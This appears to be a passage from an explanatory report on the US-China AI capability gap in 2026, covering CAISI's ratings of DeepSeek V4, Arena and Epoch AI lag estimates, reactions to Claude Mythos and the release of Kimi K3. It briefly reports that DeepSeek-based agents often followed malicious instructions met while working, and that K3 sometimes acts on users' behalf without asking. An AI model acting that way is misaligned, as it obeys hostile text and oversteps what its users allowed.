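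The table also favours V4 a little. DeepSeek chose the tests and ran the coding ones in its own software. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified under the same conditions for every model, and V4 scored 74% instead of 80.6%, while Opus 4.6 lost less than two points. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's, probably because of differences in instructions, software and token limits. V4 may have needed more tokens than CAISI allowed.

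### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI used item response theory, a method borrowed from school exam design. Pupils' marks on different exams can't be compared directly, because one exam may have been harder. Item response theory deals with this by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

Each model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

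*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The further its ability exceeds the difficulty, the closer that chance gets to 100%. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

CAISI then converted the abilities into Elo points, a scale that comes from chess. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, with a margin of error of 28 points either way. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released the day before V4, scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points, or about 2.65 in θ, means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

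Suppose GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, which means its odds are 1 to 1. V4's odds are then 1 to 14, so it succeeds about once in 15 attempts, or 7% of the time. The same 460 points look very different on easier or harder tasks:

| GPT-5.5 solves the task | V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

On a test that the best models have nearly mastered, a large difference in ability shrinks to a few percentage points. This is one reason why V4 could look level on some tests and far behind on others. CAISI's results for V4 and two American models show both:

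| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
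| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Overall rating | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

V4 is about as good as Opus 4.6 at mathematics and science, but it is far behind both American models at hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the challenges, so that score is less certain than the others.

To turn the rating into months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 resembled overall. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's leading models and found that the American line tended to run about eight months ahead.

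The rating implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 14 times V4's, which doesn't seem to match the test scores. Even on the hacking test, its odds of success are only about five times V4's. The gap in total scores is smaller because every test mixes easy and hard tasks. If a test has three equal parts, and GPT-5.5 solves the tasks in them 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, it scores 50% overall. V4, with odds 14 times lower on every task, scores 31%, and the odds calculated from those two totals differ only about twofold. So if the formula is right, the rating is a better guide than the raw scores to how two models compare on a single task.

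The formula assumes that a model has one general ability. That assumption fits V4 badly, because V4 equals GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but solves fewer than half as many hacking challenges. The eight-month lag is an average of subjects in which V4 was hardly behind and others in which it was probably more than eight months behind. It also depends on how the subjects are weighted. CAISI counted its five subjects equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning had just one test each, and PortBench made up half of software engineering. These three tests, V4's worst of the nine it took, therefore carried half the total weight. Giving most of the weight to science and mathematics could produce a much shorter lag.

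### Can outsiders trust hidden tests?

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used are held-out benchmarks, meaning their tasks are not public. Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from training models on them, deliberately or by accident, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. CAISI built PortBench and had not published a detailed description of it when it reported V4's score. Because CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, DeepSeek's defenders can reasonably complain that an American agency gave a Chinese model a poor score on a test that nobody else can see.

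CAISI answers that it committed to all its tests in advance instead of choosing them by their results. This rules out dropping the tests on which V4 did well, and CAISI published several of those. But a set of tests fixed in advance can still favour American models, for example by giving a fifth of the weight to hacking.

The use of held-out tests cannot explain all of V4's weakness, however. V4 also trailed badly on CAISI's hacking test, which is not held out and uses challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University. An independent foundation wrote the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. To check that it was running V4 properly, CAISI repeated the GPQA test that DeepSeek had run and got the same score.

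The agency's record also helps readers judge its fairness. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The findings were less sweeping than his claim. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

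Later that year CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model, and found the same pattern it would find with V4. Kimi solved 40% of the challenges in one hacking test, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%, but Kimi beat GPT-5 in one of two mathematics contests. CAISI did not estimate a lag in months in either of these evaluations.

CAISI has also published a finding that its political superiors probably disliked. In 2025 it found that an American model of similar ability cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found that V4 cost less than its American equivalent on five of seven tests. It probably wouldn't have published the second result if it only wanted to belittle Chinese models.

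Some reporting went further than CAISI's evaluation. The Decoder reported in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that Chinese models were losing ground, but CAISI describes a lead that has tended to be about eight months, which is steady rather than growing.

### Why "2.7% behind" has no meaning

Stanford's figure comes from users' votes on Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. In March 2026, a month before V4, the top American model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points. The top Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, with 1,464, and DeepSeek's best model had 1,424. The 39-point gap between the top American and Chinese models is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

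Arena's points are also an Elo scale, but here the odds are those of winning a vote against another model. A lead of *d* points means winning

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the comparisons, if ties are ignored. For 39 points that is about 56%. People preferred the American model's answer 56 times in 100 and the Chinese model's 44 times.

The percentage is meaningless because an Elo scale has no true zero. Only the differences between scores affect the odds, so the people who run a ranking can start the scale anywhere. If Arena had set every score 1,000 points lower, the same two models would have 503 and 464 points, and the American one would still win 56% of the votes, but its lead would be 8.4%. Calling a model 2.7% better is like calling a 20°C day twice as warm as a 10°C day, which is no longer true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. GPT-5.5's rating from CAISI is 57.5%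 higher than V4's, but that percentage is meaningless for the same reason.

Caixin Global nevertheless reported "near-parity", and Fortune (2026) repeated the 2.7%. The gap on Arena had indeed become small. In May 2023 GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points, enough to win about 85% of the votes. But nearly all of that change had happened by February 2025, when R1 came within five points of the top American model. The American lead then grew to 39 points over the following year, so it is odd to present the later figure as the closing of the gap.

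A model that wins 56% of votes could also be much more capable than its rival. If most people ask Arena ordinary questions that both models answer well, the votes will depend largely on style and cannot show that only one of the models can repair a large program. The four leading American companies were also within 25 points of one another. Stanford HAI warns that developers may be able to test several versions of a model privately on Arena, and that training on Arena's data improves a model's score there. Its figure is reasonable evidence that Chinese chatbots had become nearly as pleasant to use as American ones, but poor evidence of how their most advanced abilities compared.

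### Epoch AI's index and its seven months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more models than CAISI's rating and works similarly. It estimates each model's ability as a single number from its scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, it also estimates a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method to indexes with hand-chosen weights because it accounts for each test's difficulty and doesn't require every model to take every test. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

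Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long ago the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The shortest was four months.

Epoch AI's index is consistent with CAISI's result for V4. It gives V4 Pro 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150, and Opus 4.6 155. Because Epoch AI uses different tests, this is the best reason to believe that CAISI's result does not depend on CAISI's hidden tests. It also counts against reading DeepSeek's table as proof that V4 had matched Opus 4.6.

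Two groups can agree on a score, though, and still disagree about the lag. Epoch AI's published scores are enough to work out V4's lag on its release date in four ways:

| Rule | Comparison | V4's lag |
|---|---|---|
| When did an American model first score at least as high? | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8½ months |
| When was the American leader last within one point of V4's score? | Until GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6½ months |
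| When did the American trend line pass V4's score? | July 2025 | 9 months |
| How long does the frontier take, at its usual speed, to climb from V4's score to the best American model? | GPT-5.5 Pro, 12.5 points higher | nearly 11 months |

None of these rules is wrong. The 6½-month estimate comes from Epoch AI's own rule for comparing countries, and it is fragile. GPT-5 Pro is 1.05 points above V4, just outside the rule's limit. If the difference were 0.1 points smaller, the lag would drop to about five months, because the next American model to move clearly ahead came out in mid-November. V4's score is uncertain by about two points in either direction, which is nearly two months of progress at the frontier's usual speed of 14 points a year.

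The size of the gap also depends on which Chinese model is measured. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, both released earlier in April, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, with margins of error that overlap V4's. Measured by Kimi K2.6, China was about five months behind that day under the one-point rule, which is less than DeepSeek's own gap.

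### From eight points to four months

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models shows how much the rule can matter. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this gap is close to the one between the two countries. Between January and May 2026 the best open model was on average eight points behind the best closed one. At 14 points a year, eight points take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

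Yet Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months, using a more generous rule than in its comparison of countries. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the whole index many times with randomly resampled test results. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations, even if the closed one usually scored higher.

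This rule gives the benefit of the doubt to the model that is behind. Its drawback is that less certain scores make the lag shorter. If a new open model has taken only a few tests, its score can vary a lot between recalculations, and it will more easily overtake an older model in one out of 20 of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, close to the seven months from the simple calculation.

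A lag in points and a lag in months can also change differently over time. The improved V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August 2026 scored 155.2 on Epoch AI's index, which narrowed the gap with the best American model from 12.5 points in April to 7.3. But the new V4 was still eight months behind, since the first American model to reach about 155 points was GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025. The gap in points had shrunk mainly because American companies had released a much stronger model the day before the original V4 and had improved on it only slightly since.

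DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, improved even more. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a new version scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index at the end of July, up from 40 in April and above the original V4 Pro's 44. A comparison made on release day can be out of date within a few months because the model itself has been updated.

All these figures measure past lags. A government deciding how long it has to prepare needs to know how long China will take to reach today's American frontier, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. Nobody can measure that gap until China has closed it. For GPT-5 it took eight months, from August 2025 until GLM-5.1 passed its score in April 2026. For a model released today it could take more or less time, depending on chips, methods and how much Chinese developers can learn from American models. McGuire thought the gap might already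 be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. V4 is no evidence of that, since it arrived about when one would have expected from the earlier lags.

### What the scores leave out

All these measures start from the date a company released a model. Anthropic's employees were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave it to selected organisations. scaling01 converted Anthropic's own results into a score of about 161 on Epoch AI's index, higher than that of any model the public could then use. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones, perhaps because they test them more thoroughly, the real lag is longer than the public one. scaling01 guesses that testing alone might add a month, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long it had V4 before releasing it.

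The scores also leave out cost. V4 is much cheaper than the best American models, but only somewhat cheaper than an American model that can do the same work. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Michael Horowitz describes V4 as at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of about the same ability and price. It measured the total cost of solving the tasks that both models solved, because a model with a lower price per token can still cost more if it uses more tokens. On this measure, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

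A low price is of little use to customers DeepSeek can't serve. According to McGuire, the company admitted it did not have enough chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. Other companies can host the model, but they need chips too.

Reliability may matter more than any of this to a business. Stanford HAI reports that AI agents still fail about one in three attempts at structured tests. Small differences add up when a task has many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, they would score only four points apart on a test of single questions, but the first would complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time and the second about 60%.

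Agents also have to resist attempts to misuse them. In 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions they encountered while working. CAISI's evaluation of V4 did not test for this, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has fixed the problem.

CAISI's five subjects leave out some areas that favour DeepSeek, including writing. Chinese writing is one of the main things DeepSeek's customers use it for. In DeepSeek's comparison on everyday Chinese writing tasks, V4 Pro won 62.7% of the time against 34.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best foreign model the company had tried. DeepSeek was judging its own product, so the margin may be inflated. Still, V4's eight-month lag at hacking and puzzles matters little to a Chinese office that mostly drafts letters and reports.

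## AlphaGo and Claude Mythos: the alarm seen from China

Most people who announce a Sputnik moment in AI are Americans talking about China. But Chinese observers have twice reacted in much the same way to an AI system built in the West. In 2016 and 2017, AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release. Americans later cited China's response to each as a reason to worry about China.

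### AlphaGo's matches

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. The rules are short, but the game has more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so a computer cannot win by checking every line of play. Go is more than 2,500 years old, and scholars in ancient China were expected to master it.

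DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. In March 2016 the program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player who was then the best in the world.

*Excerpt*, a passage from Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, calls these victories China's "Sputnik moment". Lee reports that more than 280 million people in China, about a fifth of the population, watched the Lee Sedol match, while most Americans barely noticed it. He concedes that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. Lee used to run Google's business in China and now runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, so he saw the excitement firsthand and stood to gain from it. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) had already credited the Sputnik comparison to the New York Times.

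AlphaGo was good evidence that a Google laboratory led the world in one kind of machine learning, but weaker evidence about AI in general, since the program could only play Go. Chinese companies were not far behind even at Go. Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* (2017) reported that by March 2017 the internet company Tencent had entered its own Go program, Fine Art, in a tournament in Japan.

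### Did the matches cause the 2017 plan?

Less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, the State Council published its plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee puts the two events side by side, and some of his readers took the first to have caused the second. Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2018), a review of his book, dated the Sputnik moment to 27 May 2017 and went straight on to the plan. The order of events makes that unlikely:

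| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy names AI as one of 11 priorities |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a three-year programme for AI |
| October 2016 | The Obama White House publishes an American AI research strategy |
| March 2017 | The Chinese premier's annual report mentions AI for the first time |
| 27 May 2017 | Ke Jie loses his last game |
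| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes its plan |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council publishes it |

Officials could hardly have started the plan after Ke Jie's match. They completed it only six weeks after his last game, and it covers basic research, chips, schools, courts, pensions and defence, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Lawfare listed several national science plans that already involved AI, a national laboratory led by the search company Baidu, and a large research programme called "AI 2.0". The government also blocked live coverage of the match, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted to use his defeat to rouse the country.

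The match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate, because it came 16 months before the plan. According to Quartz, two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role.

The State Council gave other reasons. Its opening analysis, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), cites other major countries' AI strategies, China's need for a new source of growth and its ageing population, and doesn't mention Go. It also lists basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips as areas where China trailed developed countries. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the science ministry was also trying to regain control of a field in which other ministries and the national academies had been setting the agenda.

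AlphaGo therefore probably moved AI up the government's list of priorities and made the plan easier to win support for, but the policy was older than the matches. Kai-Fu Lee's evidence about money has a similar timing problem. He writes that Chinese investors responded to the plan by supplying 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, but more than half of that year had passed before the plan came out.

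### The plan as seen from Washington

Axios (2017) ran its item on the plan under "China declares AI war with US". The State Council had written about international competition and national security, but it had also promised to take part in global research and share code. AlphaGo, which had alarmed people in China, belonged to Google's parent company. In November 2017 that company's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, used the Chinese plan to alarm people in Washington. He told a conference there that China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030, the same three dates given in the plan.

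Schmidt was treating targets as forecasts, as many Americans had done with Japan's Fifth Generation project. The State Council wanted China's core AI industry to be worth 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030 (about $22 billion and $150 billion at the time), but a government can set such targets without knowing how to reach them.

The idea spread anyway. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on AI, with Schmidt as chairman and Robert Work, who had already spoken of a Sputnik moment, as his deputy. That September, Fortune (2018) described Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that China would lead within a decade as an "alarming prospect". The commission later urged the government to spend much more on AI because China might overtake the United States. Washington had reason to take the Chinese plan seriously as evidence of ambition, but it was little evidence of what Chinese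 laboratories could do.

### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. None of the named partners was Chinese.

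Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its model sound impressive, and outsiders could not try it. By 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security professionals were calmer and that some thought the wider response had been overblown. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found the model more capable than earlier ones, at a time when AI cyber capabilities were already improving quickly.

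The fullest outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separated finding a weakness from working out how to use it. An attacker needs both skills, and the announcement had combined them.

- **Using a known weakness.** Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of this skill, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was two or three months ahead.
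- **Finding new ones.** In May, 21 large organisations recorded over three and a half times as many serious flaws as they had on average in 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them for as long. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data that other AI tools had already checked, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

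Some of the public disagreement arose because several early tests used an unfinished version of the model that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, although the gain in finding flaws was unclear.

This probably meant that China had fallen further behind in hacking. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind overall that month, and V4 did worse at hacking than in most other areas. If Mythos Preview was a further seven months ahead of the American trend, the best Chinese models may have been well over a year behind it. The two estimates come from different tests, so adding them gives only a rough figure.

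### Chinese reactions

Claude is officially unavailable in China, where some people call it the "anti-China AI" because of Dario Amodei's views. Many Chinese programmers use it anyway. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a set of translated reactions from that week, found grudging respect and few people who loudly doubted what Anthropic said the model could do.

One Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The analyst had read Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos but could not test the model. Much of the post criticised Chinese security products, which mostly recognise known attacks. The analyst called for decoys that trap intruders, software that notices unusual behaviour, and a Chinese AI model for cybersecurity. These recommendations may be right, but a security specialist would also benefit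 if customers bought such products.

Other writers focused on the business. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, satirically imagined Anthropic telling companies that dangerous rivals were six to 12 months behind and then charging them for protection. More seriously, it argued that Chinese developers had assumed the leading companies would always sell their best models to everyone. If those companies stopped, developers who trailed would find it hard to distil the best models or even learn how they worked. The technology account Cyber Zen Heart read the restricted release as partly a real safety measure and partly advertising. Anthropic was refusing to let people use its strongest model while telling them how strong it was, and it planned to charge more for it than for any earlier Claude once the free credits ran out.

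Some Chinese commentators defended Anthropic's caution. The technology site GeekPark published an article in favour of holding the model back. An anonymous security researcher told the site X.PIN that if Anthropic's technical report was all true, half the people in the field might as well jump into a river. The researcher said this was an exaggeration, but warned that attacks which once took a skilled team months might soon need hardly any skill. For that reason, the researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their systems first.

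China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried that Chinese security firms would not see the model's findings early, even though Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software as American ones. The complaint is fair, but anyone in China can install a fix once an open-source program's maintainers publish it. Chinese users still lose the head start, and nobody in the project is checking purely Chinese software.

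Within weeks, commentators were using the model to support policies they already favoured. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, called the model both pressure and an opportunity, and expected leading Chinese security companies to benefit. Li Yan, of a Beijing think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, described the partners as an "exclusive AI club" in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026). Li concluded that China needed its own technology and that the world needed shared rules.

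Then in July the Chinese security company 360 launched a tool to compete with Claude Mythos and offered it only to a select group of domestic partners, according to the Gartner analysts Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026), in *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品*. Many businesses in China now had access to neither tool.

Official worry seems to have grown over the summer. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* summarizes an August news report in which unnamed people said officials in Beijing feared that Mythos and similar American models could be used against China. In public, Beijing was telling the world that AI should be open and shared, as The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* noted.

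### Bessent's uses of Mythos

The American government was alarmed too, at first about the country's banks. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bankers feared an attack that would stop them from sending money. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, traces Bessent's involvement in AI policy partly to their warnings.

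A week later Bessent presented the same model as good news. In Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026), he described it as a "step function change" that would be very difficult for a rival to match. He also put the American lead at only three to six months. That is less than the eight months CAISI, his own government's testers, would report on 1 May, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China would struggle to catch up. His praise was also awkward for the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain.

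Bessent repeatedly raised the question of who leads in AI. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, he said that China would not be discussing AI safeguards if it were ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was describing Mythos to Congress as a step towards AGI and asking for more American open models, because Chinese companies were distilling the closed ones (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

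He had used one model to argue that America was ahead, that it might fall behind, that it should talk to China and that it should publish more models. These positions don't strictly contradict one another, but a release that can support all of them gives little reason to choose one over the others.

### Anthropic's paper on 2028

Anthropic had tied Mythos to the race from the start. Its April announcement said that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Communist Party uses them for repression at home and hacking abroad.

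Anthropic quotes the Gatling gun line in a section headed "The Mythos Preview wake-up call" as a sign of how large the advance was, but the analyst's main source was Anthropic itself. The quotation shows that a Chinese specialist believed the company's account and was frightened by it. It is not further evidence that the account was correct, and Epoch AI and the AI Security Institute are much better sources on that question. The quotation also leaves out the analyst's proposed response, which was mostly to improve Chinese defences.

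Anthropic asked Washington to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese developers from using foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking tools, punish distillation, and help American companies sell AI abroad. Each of these measures would help Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and was six months away from selling shares to the public. In November the Commerce Department restricted foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, though Anthropic was only one of many asking for that.

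Is a lead of 12 to 24 months plausible? Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an elevenfold advantage is worth

ln 11 / ln 3 ≈ 2.2 years,

or about 26 months, if China's compute stands still. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the advantage is worth about 14 months. That is close to Anthropic's range. But the same formula gives 12 to 21 months for today's sevenfold advantage, and Chinese models have trailed by only seven on average. Anthropic's range is realistic only if smuggling, rented chips and distillation explain most of the difference, and if Washington can stop them.

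Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a post in his newsletter, ChinAI. He complained that Amodei had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 and now moved the date to 2028. The complaint is a little unfair, since Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates.

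Ding's objection about diffusion is stronger. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability in weeks. Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies of similar breadth and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. Electricity, for example, mattered to armed forces mainly through communications, transport and supplies. He also points out that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, so a Chinese model as good as an American one would not necessarily be used as widely.

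How quickly an AI ability takes effect depends largely on which ability it is. Hacking needs no new factories or trained regiments, and the few who had Mythos Preview put it to use quickly. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Ding's history is a better guide to drone swarms, or to an economy where millions of people must change how they work. Anthropic treats these cases as if they would all move at the same speed.

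Ding partly accepts another of Anthropic's claims, that the Communist Party would have had first access to such a model if a Chinese company had built it. China has rules on reporting software flaws to the government, but he thinks it is unclear whom they cover.

Chinese state media also replied. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper ill-timed because it came out while Trump and Xi were meeting. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* said the timing was no coincidence.

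### Jie Tang's forecast

In June Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of 2026. He had a company to promote, but his forecast was plausible, because the end of December is almost nine months after Mythos was announced and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. Also in June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were improving so fast that withholding one American model would soon make little difference.

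By early December the forecast had not visibly come true. In July Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest American models in the simulated attack that British and American testers ran. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, but a new release does not prove a match. Tang still has a few weeks, but the target has moved, because Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with the slightly stronger Mythos 5 in June and had a further version by October.

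A Chinese model that matched Mythos might also stay hidden. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that regulators in Beijing were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. It includes four forecasts of the chance that the state would keep the first such model to itself, ranging from 10% to 45%. In most of the forecasts, a restricted release like Anthropic's was at least as likely as any other outcome.

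## Kimi K3, July 2026, and the months after

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July, caused more alarm than any other Chinese model in 2026. According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), many people in the industry, including Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese company would need another six months to get so close to the best American models. Six days after the release, the White House accused Moonshot of getting that close partly by copying one of those models.

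### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Like DeepSeek's models, it is a mixture of experts, with a router that picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. According to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, about twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that changes to the design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July and did so that day, according to SemiAnalysis.

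The weights are free, but few people can run them. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 1,400 gigabytes, as much memory as 18 H100s have. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips. Most customers therefore pay Moonshot or a cloud company to run K3 for them. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, nearly four times the price of its previous model but well below the $50 that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model.

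The cost of a whole task is a better comparison than the price per token, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured it for the average task in its index. The table adds prices from Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, and Fable 5's cost per task from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Average cost per task |
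|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | $1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $2.75 |

K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5 but only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model, which scored higher than K3. People who described K3 as a cheap Chinese model were thinking of earlier Chinese models such as V4, which cost less than a twentieth as much.

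Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points and third place, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model until June. K3 also came second to Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks, which is good evidence that it was not strong only on public tests. K3 answered 46% of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for the previous Kimi. Its weak point was that when it lacked the answer, it made one up 51% of the time, up from 39%.

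K3 made headlines when Arena's users voted it first in front-end coding, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It tied with Sol in the broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

Moonshot said in its announcement that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It listed a "noticeable gap in user experience" among K3's limitations and warned that the model sometimes makes decisions on the user's behalf without asking. Much of the commentary that followed made stronger claims for K3 than Moonshot had.

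### Moonshot's earlier "DeepSeek moments"

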